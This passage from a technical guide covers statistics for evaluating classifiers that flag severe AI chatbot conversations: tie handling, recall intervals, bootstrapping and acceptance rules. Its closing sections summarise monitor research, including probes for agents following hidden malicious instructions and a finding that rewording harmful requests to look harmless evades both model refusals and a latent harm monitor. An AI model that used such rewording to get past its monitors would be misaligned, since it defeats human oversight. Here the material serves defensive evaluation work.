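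For a small validation set, a program can score every way of breaking the ties, so no estimate is needed. The four grades allow 3! × 2! × 2! × 3! = 144 orders of the ten conversations. In half of them, ranking X gets 0.686 or less, so a score near the bottom of its range is quite likely. For longer lists, an evaluator can break the ties at random a few thousand times and plot the results, since a single random tie-break only adds noise.

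More data won't necessarily narrow the range. Chládek points out that looking further down the lists reduces uncertainty about unseen items but not about ties. Grading a thousand more conversations on the same four-grade scale would mostly make the tied groups larger.

### Ties in AP correlation, NDCG and AUC

*The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* (Urbano and Marrero, 2017) derives a- and b-versions of AP correlation. The a-version measures how accurately one list reproduces a true order, and the b-version measures agreement between two observers when there is no true order. Ties near the top affect AP correlation more than ties near the bottom. In the paper's example, it was 0.883 without ties, 0.873 with ties at the bottom and 0.788 with ties at the top. Kendall's correlation depended less on the position of the ties, at 0.891, 0.874 and 0.866 in the same three cases.

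The a-version averages over ties in the list it goes down and requires only the other list to be free of them. It assumes that the tie-free list is the true order, but human grades usually have ties. An evaluator can still use the formula by going down the human list, which is the better direction for detecting missed severe cases, if the classifier's scores have no ties. In the R Project's description of the function for this measure, the first argument holds the "true" scores, so the classifier's scores would go there. With the four grades, X and Y both score 0.693, compared with 0.556 and 0.923 against the full order. If both lists have ties, the evaluator can average over many random tie-breaks.

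Urbano and Marrero left open the case where tied items are truly equal. *The Definition of a New Correlation Variant for Rankings With Ties* (Gazeel, 2025), another bachelor's thesis, proposes a rule for it. A pair counts +1 if both lists tie it or put it in the same order, −1 if they put it in opposite orders, and 0 if only one list ties it. Gazeel identifies one shortcoming, that comparing a list containing ties with its reverse doesn't give −1. For five items with one tied pair, the result is −0.8.

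The rule has a worse problem when severe cases are rare. If people grade ten of the 10,000 conversations as severe and the rest as harmless, 99.8% of all pairs are tied in the human grades. A classifier that called everything harmless would tie those pairs too, so its Kendall correlation under this rule would be 0.998. Like ordinary accuracy, the measure would mostly reflect agreement about harmless conversations.

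NDCG needs no correction for ties in the human grades, because conversations with the same grade have the same gain. For ties in the classifier's scores, *Computing Information Retrieval Performance Measures Efficiently in the Presence of Tied Scores* (McSherry and Najork, 2008) gives every tied position the average gain of the group. In the earlier NDCG example, A, B and C had gains of 15, 7 and 3. If the classifier tied them at the top, each of the first three ranks would get a gain of 25/3, and NDCG would be 0.855. The best order would give 1, and the worst, which is ranking X, would give 0.724. In McSherry and Najork's web search data, such differences were large enough to change which of several scoring methods looked better.

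For AUC, a tied pair of one severe and one non-severe item counts as half right, since half of all tie-breaks put the severe item first:

AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

A classifier that gives every conversation the same score then gets 0.5, as it should. A program that counted ties as correct would give the same classifier a perfect 1.

### A tie at the budget line

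Ties are most harmful when a group of tied items extends past the point where reviewers stop. Suppose 25 of 10,000 conversations are severe. A yes-or-no classifier flags 500, including 20 of the severe ones, and gives all 500 the same top score, but reviewers can read only 100.

McSherry and Najork calculate expected recall by giving the tied group its proportional share of the remaining places:

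expected recall at *k* = (severe items above the tie + places left × severe items in the tie / size of the tie) / all severe items

Nothing ranks above the tie here, so expected recall is (0 + 100 × 20/500)/25, or 16%. Recall could range from 0 to 80%, because the 100 conversations could include none of the 20 severe ones or all of them. If reviewers chose at random, they would find between one and seven of the severe ones about 96% of the time, which gives a recall of 4% to 28%.

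This classifier looks much better on other metrics. Its recall over all 500 flagged conversations is 80%. Its AUC is 0.88 if tied pairs get half credit, 0.76 if they all count as wrong, and 0.99 if they all count as right.

The order of the test file can also produce a misleading result. If the file lists severe conversations first and the program keeps that order among ties, all 20 will be in the top 100 and the program will report a recall of 80%. Shuffling the file removes the bias, but the result then depends on chance, so the formula is better.

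The formula assumes a random choice among tied conversations, which may not match the real queue. If reviewers read flagged conversations in order of arrival, they might finish the morning conversations every day and never reach the evening ones. An evaluator who knows how the queue orders ties should apply the same rule to the test data instead of averaging over all orders.

### When people should compare the tied items again

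The tie in this example is in the classifier's scores. People already know which 25 conversations are severe, so new human comparisons would not improve recall. The team needs a classifier with finer scores, a second model to order the 500 flagged conversations, or enough reviewers to read them all.

When many conversations tie at the top human grade and the evaluation depends on their order, people should compare those conversations again. The order matters when the top grade contains more conversations than reviewers can read. If people grade 500 conversations as severe but reviewers can read only 100, the grades don't determine which 100 the classifier should have ranked first. The order also matters when it could change which classifier the team chooses.

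Three comparisons can be enough to separate rankings X and Y. With the four grades, both have an RBO of 0.764 and a range of 0.635 to 1. Suppose raters compare A, B and C in pairs, agree on the order A, B, C, and leave the other ties in place. X then scores 0.659, with a range of 0.635 to 0.686, and Y scores 0.973, with a range of 0.949 to 1. The ranges no longer overlap, so breaking the remaining ties can't change which ranking scores higher.

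If the top grade holds ten conversations and reviewers can read 100, comparing the ten again won't change recall at 100. It is worth doing only if the team cares about the order in which reviewers read them. If raters still split evenly after comparing two conversations directly, the evaluator should leave them tied and report the range.

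## How uncertain the result is when severe cases are few

Recall and RBO look precise even when a handful of conversations determine them. Ties are one reason to report a range instead of a single score. The table illustrates four other reasons with the set of 10,000 conversations, ten of which are severe.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect in the example |
|---|---|
| Few severe cases | A classifier that catches seven of ten might catch anywhere from 35% to 93% in the long run |
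| Sampling of low scorers | One severe conversation found in the bottom band stands for forty, so finding one more or one fewer changes recall greatly |
| Disagreement among raters | If another rater calls one of the ten moderate, recall becomes 6/9 (67%) or 7/9 (78%) |
| Unlabelled items | Nobody knows how many severe conversations are among those that had no chance of being labelled |

More labels of the same kind reduce some of these and leave others untouched, so an evaluator should estimate them separately before combining them.

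### What a perfect score on 30 cases shows

Suppose an evaluator gathers 30 severe conversations without using the classifier's scores, and the classifier catches all 30. A classifier whose true recall is *r* catches *n* out of *n* with probability *r<sup>n</sup>*. With a recall of 90.5%, that probability is 5% for 30 cases, so even a classifier that misses almost one severe case in ten would get a perfect score one time in twenty. The one-sided 95% lower bound after a perfect score is:

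lower bound on recall = 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

As a quick approximation, the miss rate could be as high as 3/*n*, or 10% here. A two-sided 95% interval uses 0.025 instead of 0.05, which reduces the lower bound on the catch rate to 88%. When there are some misses, statistical software can compute the equivalent interval, called the Clopper–Pearson or exact binomial interval. For seven out of ten, it runs from 35% to 93%.

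The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when there are no misses, because the standard error is then zero and the interval for recall runs from 100% to 100%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, compared methods on samples of 20 and found that nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true proportion only 85% of the time on average. The exact interval contained it 97.7% of the time and the Wilson interval, a common alternative, 95.3%. The exact interval is slightly too wide on average, but it suits a safety claim because its coverage never falls below the nominal 95%.

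This assumes the 30 cases are independent. If they came from three users who each repeated one kind of request ten times, the sample would be closer to three cases than to 30, and the lower bound for three out of three is 37%.

### A 100% result that rests on two cases

In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) used pairs of language models to grade answers from 21 other open-weight language models for factual errors, on a scale from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication, such as an invented court case). In a pilot test of these judges, one expert also graded 100 answers from three of the models. The judges' recall was 100% at each of three severity thresholds.

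The pilot's results are given as rates, but the counts can be calculated from them. At a threshold of 2.5, precision was 0.182, or 2/11, so there were 4.5 false alarms for every severe answer. Specificity, the share of non-severe answers that the judges left unflagged, was 0.908. If *S* of the 100 answers were severe, the share of non-severe answers flagged was 4.5*S*/(100 − *S*). This must equal 1 − 0.908 = 0.092, so *S* = 2. The same calculation works for the other thresholds.

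| Threshold | Severe according to the expert | Flagged by the judges | Sensitivity, with two-sided 95% interval | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 or higher | 8 | 24 | 100% (63–100%) | 33% |
| 2.5 or higher | 2 | 11 | 100% (16–100%) | 18% |
| 3.0 or higher | 2 | 9 | 100% (16–100%) | 22% |

The three perfect scores overlap, because any answer graded 3.0 or higher also counts toward the 2.5 and 2.0 thresholds. The same two answers make up all of the 3.0 and 2.5 rows and a quarter of the 2.0 row. Guessing is an unlikely explanation, since judges that flagged 11 answers at random would include both severe ones only about 1% of the time. But judges that miss half of all severe errors would still catch both a quarter of the time.

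Low precision is the clearer finding. At the middle threshold, the judges flagged more than five times as many answers as the expert did. Wang attributes this to overcalling and examined it in a separate audit of 340 answers that judges had scored 2.0. One expert thought 33.5% of them deserved 0 or 0.5, often because the judge had penalised a correct answer for its caveats or rounding. Flagging more answers also makes high sensitivity easier to reach, so sensitivity is best read alongside precision.

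Even a large benchmark can yield too few severe errors for a precise estimate. The study summarizes each model's severe errors with a slope, which describes how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. Mistral Small 24B made 5,435 errors, but only 41 were severe enough to be used in calculating its slope, and the slope's 95% interval ran from 1.06 to 1.45. Llama 3.1 8B had 965 errors above its own, lower cut-off, and its interval was a quarter as wide.

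### Estimating recall from a sample of low scorers

Recall across all traffic depends on how many severe cases the classifier scored low, and people can label only a sample of the low-scoring conversations. Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations and the classifier flags 200. Reviewers read all 200 and find 60 severe ones. They also read a random 1,000 of the other 99,800 and find one more.

Among the conversations people read, the classifier caught 60 of 61, or 98%. That figure is badly wrong as an estimate of recall, because reviewers read every flagged conversation but only about one in 100 of the rest. The evaluator has to scale up the second count:

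estimated missed cases = 99,800 × 1/1,000 = 99.8

estimated recall = 60/(60 + 99.8) = 38%

The exact interval for one in 1,000 runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%. Multiplying by 99,800 gives between 2.5 and 555 missed cases, and recall is therefore somewhere between 10% and 96%. Other samples from the same traffic could easily have given very different estimates:

| Severe cases found in the 1,000 | Estimated missed | Estimated recall | 95% range |
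|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 14–100% |
| 1 | 100 | 38% | 10–96% |
| 2 | 200 | 23% | 8–71% |
| 3 | 299 | 17% | 6–49% |

If the classifier misses 100 cases, the sample has about a 37% chance of containing none of them, and the evaluator would then report perfect recall. Webber points out that this gives people who test their own system an incentive to keep the sample small. The average estimate also tends to be too high. In one of his examples, with 100 labels in each group, true recall was 25% but the mean estimate was 31%.

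Treating the 61 severe conversations as one simple sample and putting 38% into the textbook formula gives an interval of 25% to 50%. That is far too narrow, because 60 of the 61 carry no information about how many cases the classifier missed. In simulations based on searches for documents in lawsuits, where relevant documents are often rare, intervals of this kind contained the true recall only 70% of the time. A normal approximation that accounted for the two sampling rates did so 86% of the time. That approximation can also produce impossible values, such as the range of 49% to 107% it gave for one team's recall in a 2009 evaluation of legal searches.

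Webber recommends simulating the number of severe cases in each group. The method starts from a weak assumption about the rate of severe cases, equivalent to having already seen half a severe case and half a non-severe one, and updates that assumption with the labels. The evaluator draws many possible counts for each group, calculates recall for each pair of counts, and takes the middle 95% of the results. Here the range is about 11% to 85%. It is narrower than the exact range, which is designed to be cautious, but its coverage still averaged 95% in all three of Webber's simulated settings.

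Labeling more low scorers would help most, because reviewers have already read every flagged conversation. If they read 4,000 low scorers and found four severe cases, the estimate would stay the same but the exact range would shrink to 19–69%. If they read 10,000 and found ten, the range would be 25–56%. If they had instead read only half of the flagged conversations and found 30 severe ones, uncertainty about the flagged group alone would put recall between about 30% and 44%. A team that can't label everything it flags could give 20% of its labels to flagged items and 80% to unflagged ones. That split gave close to the narrowest intervals in Webber's tests, though it leaves fewer labels for estimating precision.

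The same arithmetic applies to the three-band sample for the 10,000 conversations. Suppose the sample contains one severe conversation from the middle band, which stands for four, and none among the 200 from the bottom band. Estimated recall is 7/11, or 64%. But the bottom band holds 8,000 conversations, and finding no severe ones in 200 is compatible with up to about 118 in the whole band. With that many, recall would be 5%.

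### Uncertain labels

Those intervals are calculated as if every human label were correct. If a rater mistakenly labels one in every 1,000 harmless conversations as severe, a sample of 1,000 low-scoring conversations will contain one false severe label on average. A perfect classifier would then appear to have a recall of 38%. Several people should therefore check each severe label in the low-scoring group. They should also check a random set of labels that agree with the classifier, because correcting only the disagreements would favour it.

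Comparing two models on subjective labels can require more ratings than most projects collect. In the simulations of *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), even 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each before a difference in mean absolute error was statistically significant. For a given labelling budget, more ratings per item helped most with mean absolute error, while more items helped most with counts of which model did better on each item. Measuring recall on severe cases probably requires more items first, because extra ratings of the same ten conversations can't show how the classifier handles other severe conversations.

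Ratings also aren't independent when the same person rates many items, because a harsh rater is harsh on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared simulations that ignored this dependence with ones that tracked each rater. On DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, tracking raters raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100. On a toxicity dataset, giving separate groups of raters their own batches of items raised the best number from nine to 20. Evaluators who don't account for which rater gave each rating will tend to find differences between models too easily.

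### Bootstrapping a rank measure

Exact confidence intervals work for recall and precision, which are proportions. RBO, AP correlation and NDCG have no simple formula for an interval, so evaluators often use the bootstrap. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, so some items appear twice or more and others not at all. It recalculates the measure on that sample, repeats both steps a few thousand times and reports the range covering the middle 95% of the results.

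What the program resamples determines which question the interval answers:

| Resampled | Question |
|---|---|
| Items | Would the score hold for other conversations from the same service? |
| Raters | Would it hold if other people had labelled these conversations? |
| Both | Would it hold with other conversations and other people? |

A team that wants its results to generalise to next month's traffic and raters needs the last version. The program should draw whole raters, with all their ratings, so that a harsh rater stays harsh in every resample. If the data come from a stratified sample, it should also resample each band separately and keep the sampling weights.

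Resampling raters works poorly when there are few of them. With three raters, only 22% of resamples contain all three, and 11% contain one person three times. An alternative is to resample the ratings within each item, but *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) notes that the bootstrap generally works better with 20 or more observations. The paper tested this method on word-similarity data with 13 ratings per item and got a reliability of 0.943, close to the 0.940 found by repeating the study. But if a conversation has only three ratings and all of them are "severe", every resample will be all "severe" too, although a fourth person might disagree. With so few raters, it is more honest to show how the score changes when each one is left out.

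The bootstrap is also unreliable when severe cases are few. If a classifier caught 30 of 30 severe cases, every resample gives 100% recall, and the interval has no width. In the example with one severe case among 1,000 low scorers, about 37% of resamples contain no copy of that case, so the interval for recall extends from 17% to 100%. Exact intervals are better for proportions based on so few cases.

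#### Comparing two classifiers

When two classifiers score the same conversations, the evaluator should use the same items for both in each resample and look at the difference between their scores. If classifier P catches 24 of 30 severe cases and classifier Q catches 18, their exact intervals (61–92% and 41–77%) overlap, which might suggest that the 20-percentage-point difference could easily be luck.

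Suppose classifier P catches 24 of 30 severe cases and classifier Q catches 18. If Q catches nothing that P misses, they differ on six cases, all caught by P. For equally good classifiers, such a one-sided split in either direction has a probability of about 3%. A paired bootstrap puts the difference in recall between 7 and 37 percentage points. Resampling separately for each classifier would give roughly −3 to 43, because it ignores that both caught the same 18 cases and missed the same six. If instead P caught nine cases that Q missed and Q caught three that P missed, the totals could still be 24 and 18, but the probability of a split at least that uneven would be about 15%. The recall figures are the same in both situations, so the report should include the number of cases that only one classifier caught.

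#### Duplicates and missing cases

Resampling items distorts RBO by creating ties that the original data did not have. If conversation A is drawn twice, both copies have the same human rank and the same classifier score, so they are tied on both lists. Breaking these ties by identifier inflates the score, as it does for ordinary ties, while averaging over tie-breaks lowers it. Suppose a resample of ten contains the top-ranked conversation A twice and eight others once each, and the classifier orders them all perfectly. The two lists start with the same copy of A only half the time, so finite RBO at *p* = 0.8 averages 0.888 instead of 1.

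The top of a resampled list is also unstable because the worst conversations are often missing. A given item is missing from about 35% of resamples when the list has ten items, and from 37% when it has 10,000. Only a quarter of resamples of the ten conversations contain all of A, B and C. Another 27% contain at most one of the three, and in those ranking X makes no mistake, because its only mistake is to reverse the order of A, B and C. A bootstrap interval for X's RBO would mostly reflect which of the three conversations were drawn.

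It is better to resample whole lists. A team that has ranked conversations for 30 days can compute RBO for each day, then resample the 30 scores. Each list keeps its own worst cases and contains no duplicates. This measures how much the average varies between days, so it needs enough days with severe cases to be useful. With only one short list, an interval would add little, so the evaluator should print both rankings and say which conversations moved.

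#### Why ranks resist the bootstrap

Even with plenty of data, the bootstrap can be misleading about which items rank first. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, studied rankings in which each position depends on an estimate, such as hospitals ranked by performance. A list of conversations ranked by average human rating has the same structure.

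They proved that the standard bootstrap generally fails for ranks when two true values are tied or nearly tied. Suppose A and B are equally severe. In repeated studies with new raters, each would rank first half the time. In any one study, however, A's average will be slightly higher or lower than B's by chance, and the bootstrap treats that gap as real. Their theorem implies that the bootstrap's estimated probability that A is worse is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, however many raters there are. In one study out of ten, it would be above 95% or below 5%, and the evaluator would wrongly report that one case is clearly worse than the other.

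Hall and Miller propose drawing fewer ratings in each resample than the data contain. Smaller resamples are noisier, so a small accidental gap no longer looks decisive. The number drawn has to be large but still a small fraction of the total, which is impossible with five ratings per conversation. Even this method can fail when the true gap is about the size of the sampling error, as is likely among the most severe conversations. The standard bootstrap still gets the rough length of intervals for ranks right in the settings they examined, but its probabilities for close pairs are unreliable.

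A safer method estimates the differences between items and works out the ranks from those. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) applies this method to political parties. It computes an interval for every pairwise difference, with a probability of about 95% that all the intervals are correct. If conversation A is clearly worse than six of the other nine and none is clearly worse than A, then A's rank is between 1 (the worst) and 4. Near-ties widen the range of possible ranks.

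Reports that give recall at several review budgets need a similar allowance for making several claims at once. *Inference for Hit Enrichment Curves, with Applications to Drug Discovery* (2019) develops confidence bands for the same problem in drug discovery, where chemists test only the highest-ranked fraction of molecules and plot the share of all useful ones found. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the budgets. With three budgets, the exact interval for seven of ten widens from 35–93% to about 29–96%. According to the paper, a method called sup-*t* should do better, because it uses the narrowest band that still covers the whole set of recall values.

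### RBO when part of a list is unlabelled

Sometimes people have ranked only the worst few conversations, or a vendor's classifier returns only its highest-scoring ones, so the rest of the list is unknown. Webber and colleagues designed RBO for such lists and defined three values for it, each based on a different assumption about the unseen ranks.

Suppose the human list begins A, B, C and the classifier's begins B, C, D. Agreement is 0 at depth 1, 1/2 at depth 2 and 2/3 at depth 3. With *p* at 0.8, these depths contribute 0.165 to the score. Depths beyond 3 carry the remaining weight of 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or 0.512.

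| Value | Assumption below rank 3 | RBO |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | No further conversation appears on both lists | 0.325 |
| Extrapolated | Agreement stays at 2/3 | 0.165 + 0.512 × 2/3 = 0.507 |
| Maximum | Missing matches appear as early as possible, so agreement is 1 from depth 4 | 0.165 + 0.512 = 0.677 |

The minimum is above 0.165 because B and C still count at every later depth, though for a shrinking share of the list. For two lists of length *k* with *X* items in common, the part added for the unseen ranks is:

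(1 − *p*)/*p* × *X* × [ln(1/(1 − *p*)) − Σ *p<sup>d</sup>*/*d*], with *d* from 1 to *k*

The score has a range because we don't know where the classifier ranked A, the worst conversation. The maximum assumes that A is at rank 4, and the minimum assumes that it never appears. Most papers report the extrapolated value, which assumes that the classifier agrees with people about the unseen conversations as well as it does at the last visible depth. That assumption could be badly wrong if the classifier has a serious blind spot.

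On a fixed validation set, both lists must contain the same ten conversations once complete, so the assumption behind the minimum cannot hold. Finite RBO must therefore lie between 0.436 and 0.639. The two lists are the beginnings of the human ranking and of ranking Z, which puts A last and has a finite RBO of 0.561.

The gap between the minimum and maximum RBO is smaller for longer lists and smaller values of *p*. Corsi and Urbano measured this gap by cutting artificial rankings short at random points. When the shorter list had 25 items or fewer, the average gap was 0.01 at *p* = 0.8 but 0.20 at *p* = 0.95. With more than 50 items, it was 0.01 even at *p* = 0.95. Ties also widen the range. In one example with six items on each list, unseen items alone put RBO between 0.619 and 0.747, and ties widened that range to 0.471–0.973. Corsi and Urbano recommend always computing the combined range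 and reporting it whenever it is large enough to matter.

Rank-biased precision has similar lower and upper limits. The software by Moffat and colleagues distinguishes items that people judged non-severe from items nobody judged. Its lower score counts the unjudged items as non-severe, and its upper score counts them all as severe, which is absurd for rare harms. With *p* at 0.99 and labels for only the first 100 conversations, the gap between the two scores is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 0.37. *Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Precision* (2016) instead gives each unjudged item a probability of being relevant and derives the distribution of the score. If one in 9,900 unread conversations is severe, the unread conversations would add only about 0.00004 to the score on average. A random sample of them can provide an estimate of that probability, with all the uncertainty already described.

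### How many severe cases are enough

An evaluator should choose the sample size before labelling starts, based on the claim the team wants to make. The table gives the number of independently collected severe cases needed for a one-sided 95% lower bound on recall.

| Recall to be shown | With no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
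| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These are minimums, and a good classifier will often fail such a small test. One with a true recall of 95% has a 23% chance of catching all 29 cases. The evaluator needs about 180 severe cases to give it an 80% chance of showing that its recall is at least 90%. The evaluator also has to fix the number of permitted misses in advance, because adding cases after each failure until the classifier passes would invalidate the bound.

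If one conversation in 1,000 is severe, reviewers labelling at random would need about 29,000 labels to find 29 severe cases and 180,000 to find 180. Reading all the flagged conversations and a sample of the others usually takes fewer labels, but still many. In the example with 60 severe cases among the 200 flagged, a recall of at least 90% means that the classifier missed no more than six. To rule out seven or more, reviewers would have to read about 35,000 of the 99,800 unflagged conversations and find no severe cases. Showing that recall is at least 50% would take about 4,800 labels, again with none severe.

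Combining several days makes the stricter target more practical. Over ten similar days, reviewers would find about 600 severe cases among the flagged conversations, and a recall of 90% would allow 66 misses among the 998,000 low-scoring ones. To rule out more misses than that, reviewers would have to label about 44,000 low-scoring conversations, or 4,400 a day, and find no severe cases. The result would describe average recall over the ten days, as long as nobody changed the classifier during that time.

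## Reading the measures together and deciding whether a classifier is good enough

Different measures can favour different classifiers, even when the test has plenty of severe cases. Four measures cover most decisions: recall at the review budget, one top-weighted measure, calibration among the highest-scored items, and AUC for the full range. Each needs an uncertainty interval. Reporting the score of a random ordering alongside them also helps, as *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) does for six measures of how well a system prioritises security alerts. That study also averages its six measures into a composite, which is a bad idea for severe cases because a high AUC could make up for low recall.

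### A scorecard for two classifiers

Suppose people label every conversation from 20 days, 200,000 in all, and find ten severe ones each day. Few teams could label this many, but doing so keeps sampling weights out of the example. Reviewers read 100 conversations a day. Before they start, an on-call specialist looks at about the first five on the list, so the team sets *p* to 0.8 for the top-weighted measure. Brackets show 95% intervals.

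| Measure | Random order | Classifier 3 | Classifier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at 100 a day | 1% | 85% (79–90%) | 75% (68–81%) |
| Rank-biased precision, share of maximum | 0.001 | 0.33 (0.25–0.40) | 0.69 (0.64–0.74) |
| Severe cases implied by the scores / found, top 100 | – | 2.4 (2.0–2.7) | 1.1 (0.9–1.3) |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.960 (0.942–0.978) | 0.990 (0.987–0.993) |

Classifier 3 put 170 of the 200 severe conversations in the daily top 100, but only 40 of them in the first five places. Classifier 4 put 150 in the top 100 and 90 in the first five.

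For the review queue, the team should choose classifier 3, which finds one more severe conversation a day than classifier 4. Both ran on the same conversations, so their recall can be compared directly even though the intervals overlap slightly. Classifier 3 caught 35 severe conversations that classifier 4 missed, and classifier 4 caught 15 that classifier 3 missed, which puts the difference in recall between about 3 and 17 percentage points.

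For the on-call specialist, classifier 4 is far better. If a service suspended the accounts behind the first five conversations each day, 60 in 100 suspensions would be wrong with classifier 3 and 10 in 100 with classifier 4. Classifier 4 is also the safer choice for counting, because classifier 3's scores imply 400 severe conversations in the queue, while people found 170. Recalibrating classifier 3 could correct that count but couldn't move the right conversations into the first five places.

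The AUC row reflects how far down each classifier ranked the conversations it missed. Classifier 4's misses rank about 350th on average, and classifier 3's about 2,500th. If the team expected to read several hundred conversations a day, it should also compare recall at that number, because classifier 4 might overtake classifier 3. The team could also run both classifiers, which together caught 185 of the 200, though reading both lists could take up to twice as long.

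### What disagreement between the measures means

| Pattern | Likely reason | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| High AUC, low recall at the budget | Severe cases rank above most of the list but below the point where reviewers stop | Read further, or have a second model reorder the top few hundred |
| High recall at the budget, lower AUC | A few severe cases rank very low | Usable for a queue, but someone should check whether the misses share a kind of harm |
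| High recall at the budget, weak top-weighted score | Severe cases are scattered through the queue | Usable if reviewers finish the queue every day, poor for urgent cases |
| Good order, poor calibration | Scores are too high or too low but in the right order | Usable for a queue, not for counts or for thresholds taken from the stated scores |
| Good calibration, low recall at the budget | Scores are right on average but separate the cases poorly | Usable for counts, not for a queue |

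Two classifiers can also match on the whole scorecard and send reviewers different conversations. *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* (2026) makes this point about hospital alerts. Rearranging the scores among patients without sepsis leaves AUC unchanged but can replace most of the names on the alert list. In the example of 10,000 conversations, 93 of the 100 that reviewers read are false alarms. A new version of the classifier could replace all 93 with other false alarms without changing recall, precision or AUC.

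A new classifier's false alarms may be concentrated among people who write in a particular language or talk about their own mental health. Before replacing a classifier, a team should measure how much the old and new lists of flagged conversations overlap, and read a sample of the newly flagged ones.

### An acceptance rule fixed before the test

The team should write down what counts as good enough before anyone sees a score. For the review queue, the rule might be:

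1. The test contains at least 150 severe conversations. If it doesn't, the result is "not enough evidence", which is neither a pass nor a fail.
2. The one-sided 95% lower bound on recall at 100 a day is at least 75%.
3. The classifier finds more severe conversations than the current keyword filter at the same number of false alarms.
4. Recall is at least 60% in every language with 30 or more severe conversations.

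Classifier 3 meets the second condition with a lower bound of 80%, and classifier 4 fails it with a lower bound just under 70%. Classifier 4 would have passed if the rule had required only an estimate of 75%. A rule for automatic suspensions would need different conditions, such as a limit on wrongful suspensions.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how such a rule can prevent a monitor from passing on a high AUC alone. Gao tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations to predict, among other things, whether an AI agent will follow malicious instructions hidden in its data. The rule required 80% detection at thresholds set for 5% and 10% false alarms, and at least 40 positive cases in the hidden-instruction test. That test had 38, so Gao labelled the result "support-insufficient" rather than add cases to reach 40. One monitor in the test had an AUC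 of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases at the threshold set for 5% false alarms.

In another of Gao's tests, the monitor raised no alarms because there were too few harmless cases to set a threshold. Showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 5% takes at least 59 independent harmless cases, the same minimum as for showing a recall of 95%, and Gao had 23. A careless report could have presented the absence of alarms as a false alarm rate of zero.

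The rule also has to define what counts as one case. If a classifier scores every message and has a 5% false alarm rate per message, a harmless conversation with ten messages has about a 40% chance of triggering an alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Reviewers read whole conversations, so the limit should apply per conversation.

### Agreement between experts: MIT's AI Incident Tracker

A threshold such as 75% needs some justification, usually the human ceiling, which is how well human raters agree with each other. The better they agree, the more demanding that standard is.

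The AI Incident Tracker at MIT uses a language model to rate the harm described in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Other researchers already use its ratings as data. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 30 severity ratings for each of 1,498 incidents. In MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, the developers say the tracker agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but they still list the supporting article as forthcoming.

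The published evidence is a pilot study, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm, and the quadratic weighted kappa for their severity ratings was only 0.31. They then resolved their disagreements, and the researchers compared eight models' ratings with the agreed ones. Several models matched or exceeded 0.31 without changes to the prompt.

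The pilot does not show that the tool recognises the worst incidents. The researchers chose the ten incidents to cover different areas of risk, not different levels of severity, and they report one kappa for all levels. The tracker now rates 13 categories of harm on five levels, but the pilot did not include the three newer categories, among them psychological harm and child sexual exploitation.

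The comparison also favours the models. The human figure measures agreement between the two reviewers, while the model figures measure each model's agreement with the consensus. Suppose each reviewer gets 80% of ratings right, their errors are independent, and discussion corrects all of them. The reviewers would agree with each other on about 64% of ratings, but an equally accurate model would match the consensus on 80%. Leaving out one reviewer at a time, as in computing the human ceiling, avoids this problem but needs at least three reviewers.

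*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds incidents matching a question, such as how often chatbots encourage self-harm, and estimates how many cases each report describes. An appendix compares model–human agreement with human–human agreement, which the paper calls a sanity check rather than a test with enough data to show equivalence.

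MIT plans a larger study and a held-out set of incidents. To support a claim about severe harm, that study should deliberately include many incidents that either the tool or a person placed in the top two levels, and report the full table comparing human grades with the tool's.

### A cheap baseline at the same false alarm rate

A classifier can approach the human ceiling and still be no better than a simpler method. The evaluator should compare them at the same number of false alarms, because any classifier catches more if it flags more. Suppose a keyword filter flags 50 conversations a day, of which four are severe. The evaluator goes down the classifier's ranked list until it reaches 46 false alarms, then counts the severe conversations found so far. If there are four or fewer, the classifier is no better than the filter at that number of false alarms.

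Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used this method on Latent Guard, a monitor that uses a model's internal activations to flag harmful requests. Their baseline was the model's own refusal, which requires nothing extra. They reworded 2,248 requests so that the harmful ones looked harmless and the harmless ones looked harmful, then tested them on 15 open models. The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless requests. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model had refused.

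| Detector | Harmful requests caught (median) |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, read at the end of the request | 23% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 24% |
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier | 40% |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 44% |

The version with the highest score tracked the model's own decision to refuse. This makes it a poor independent check, because a wording that stops the model from refusing tends to get past the monitor too. On ordinary held-out requests, every detector that the researchers trained or tested had an AUC of at least 0.96, so an evaluator who used only those requests would have had little reason to prefer one over another.

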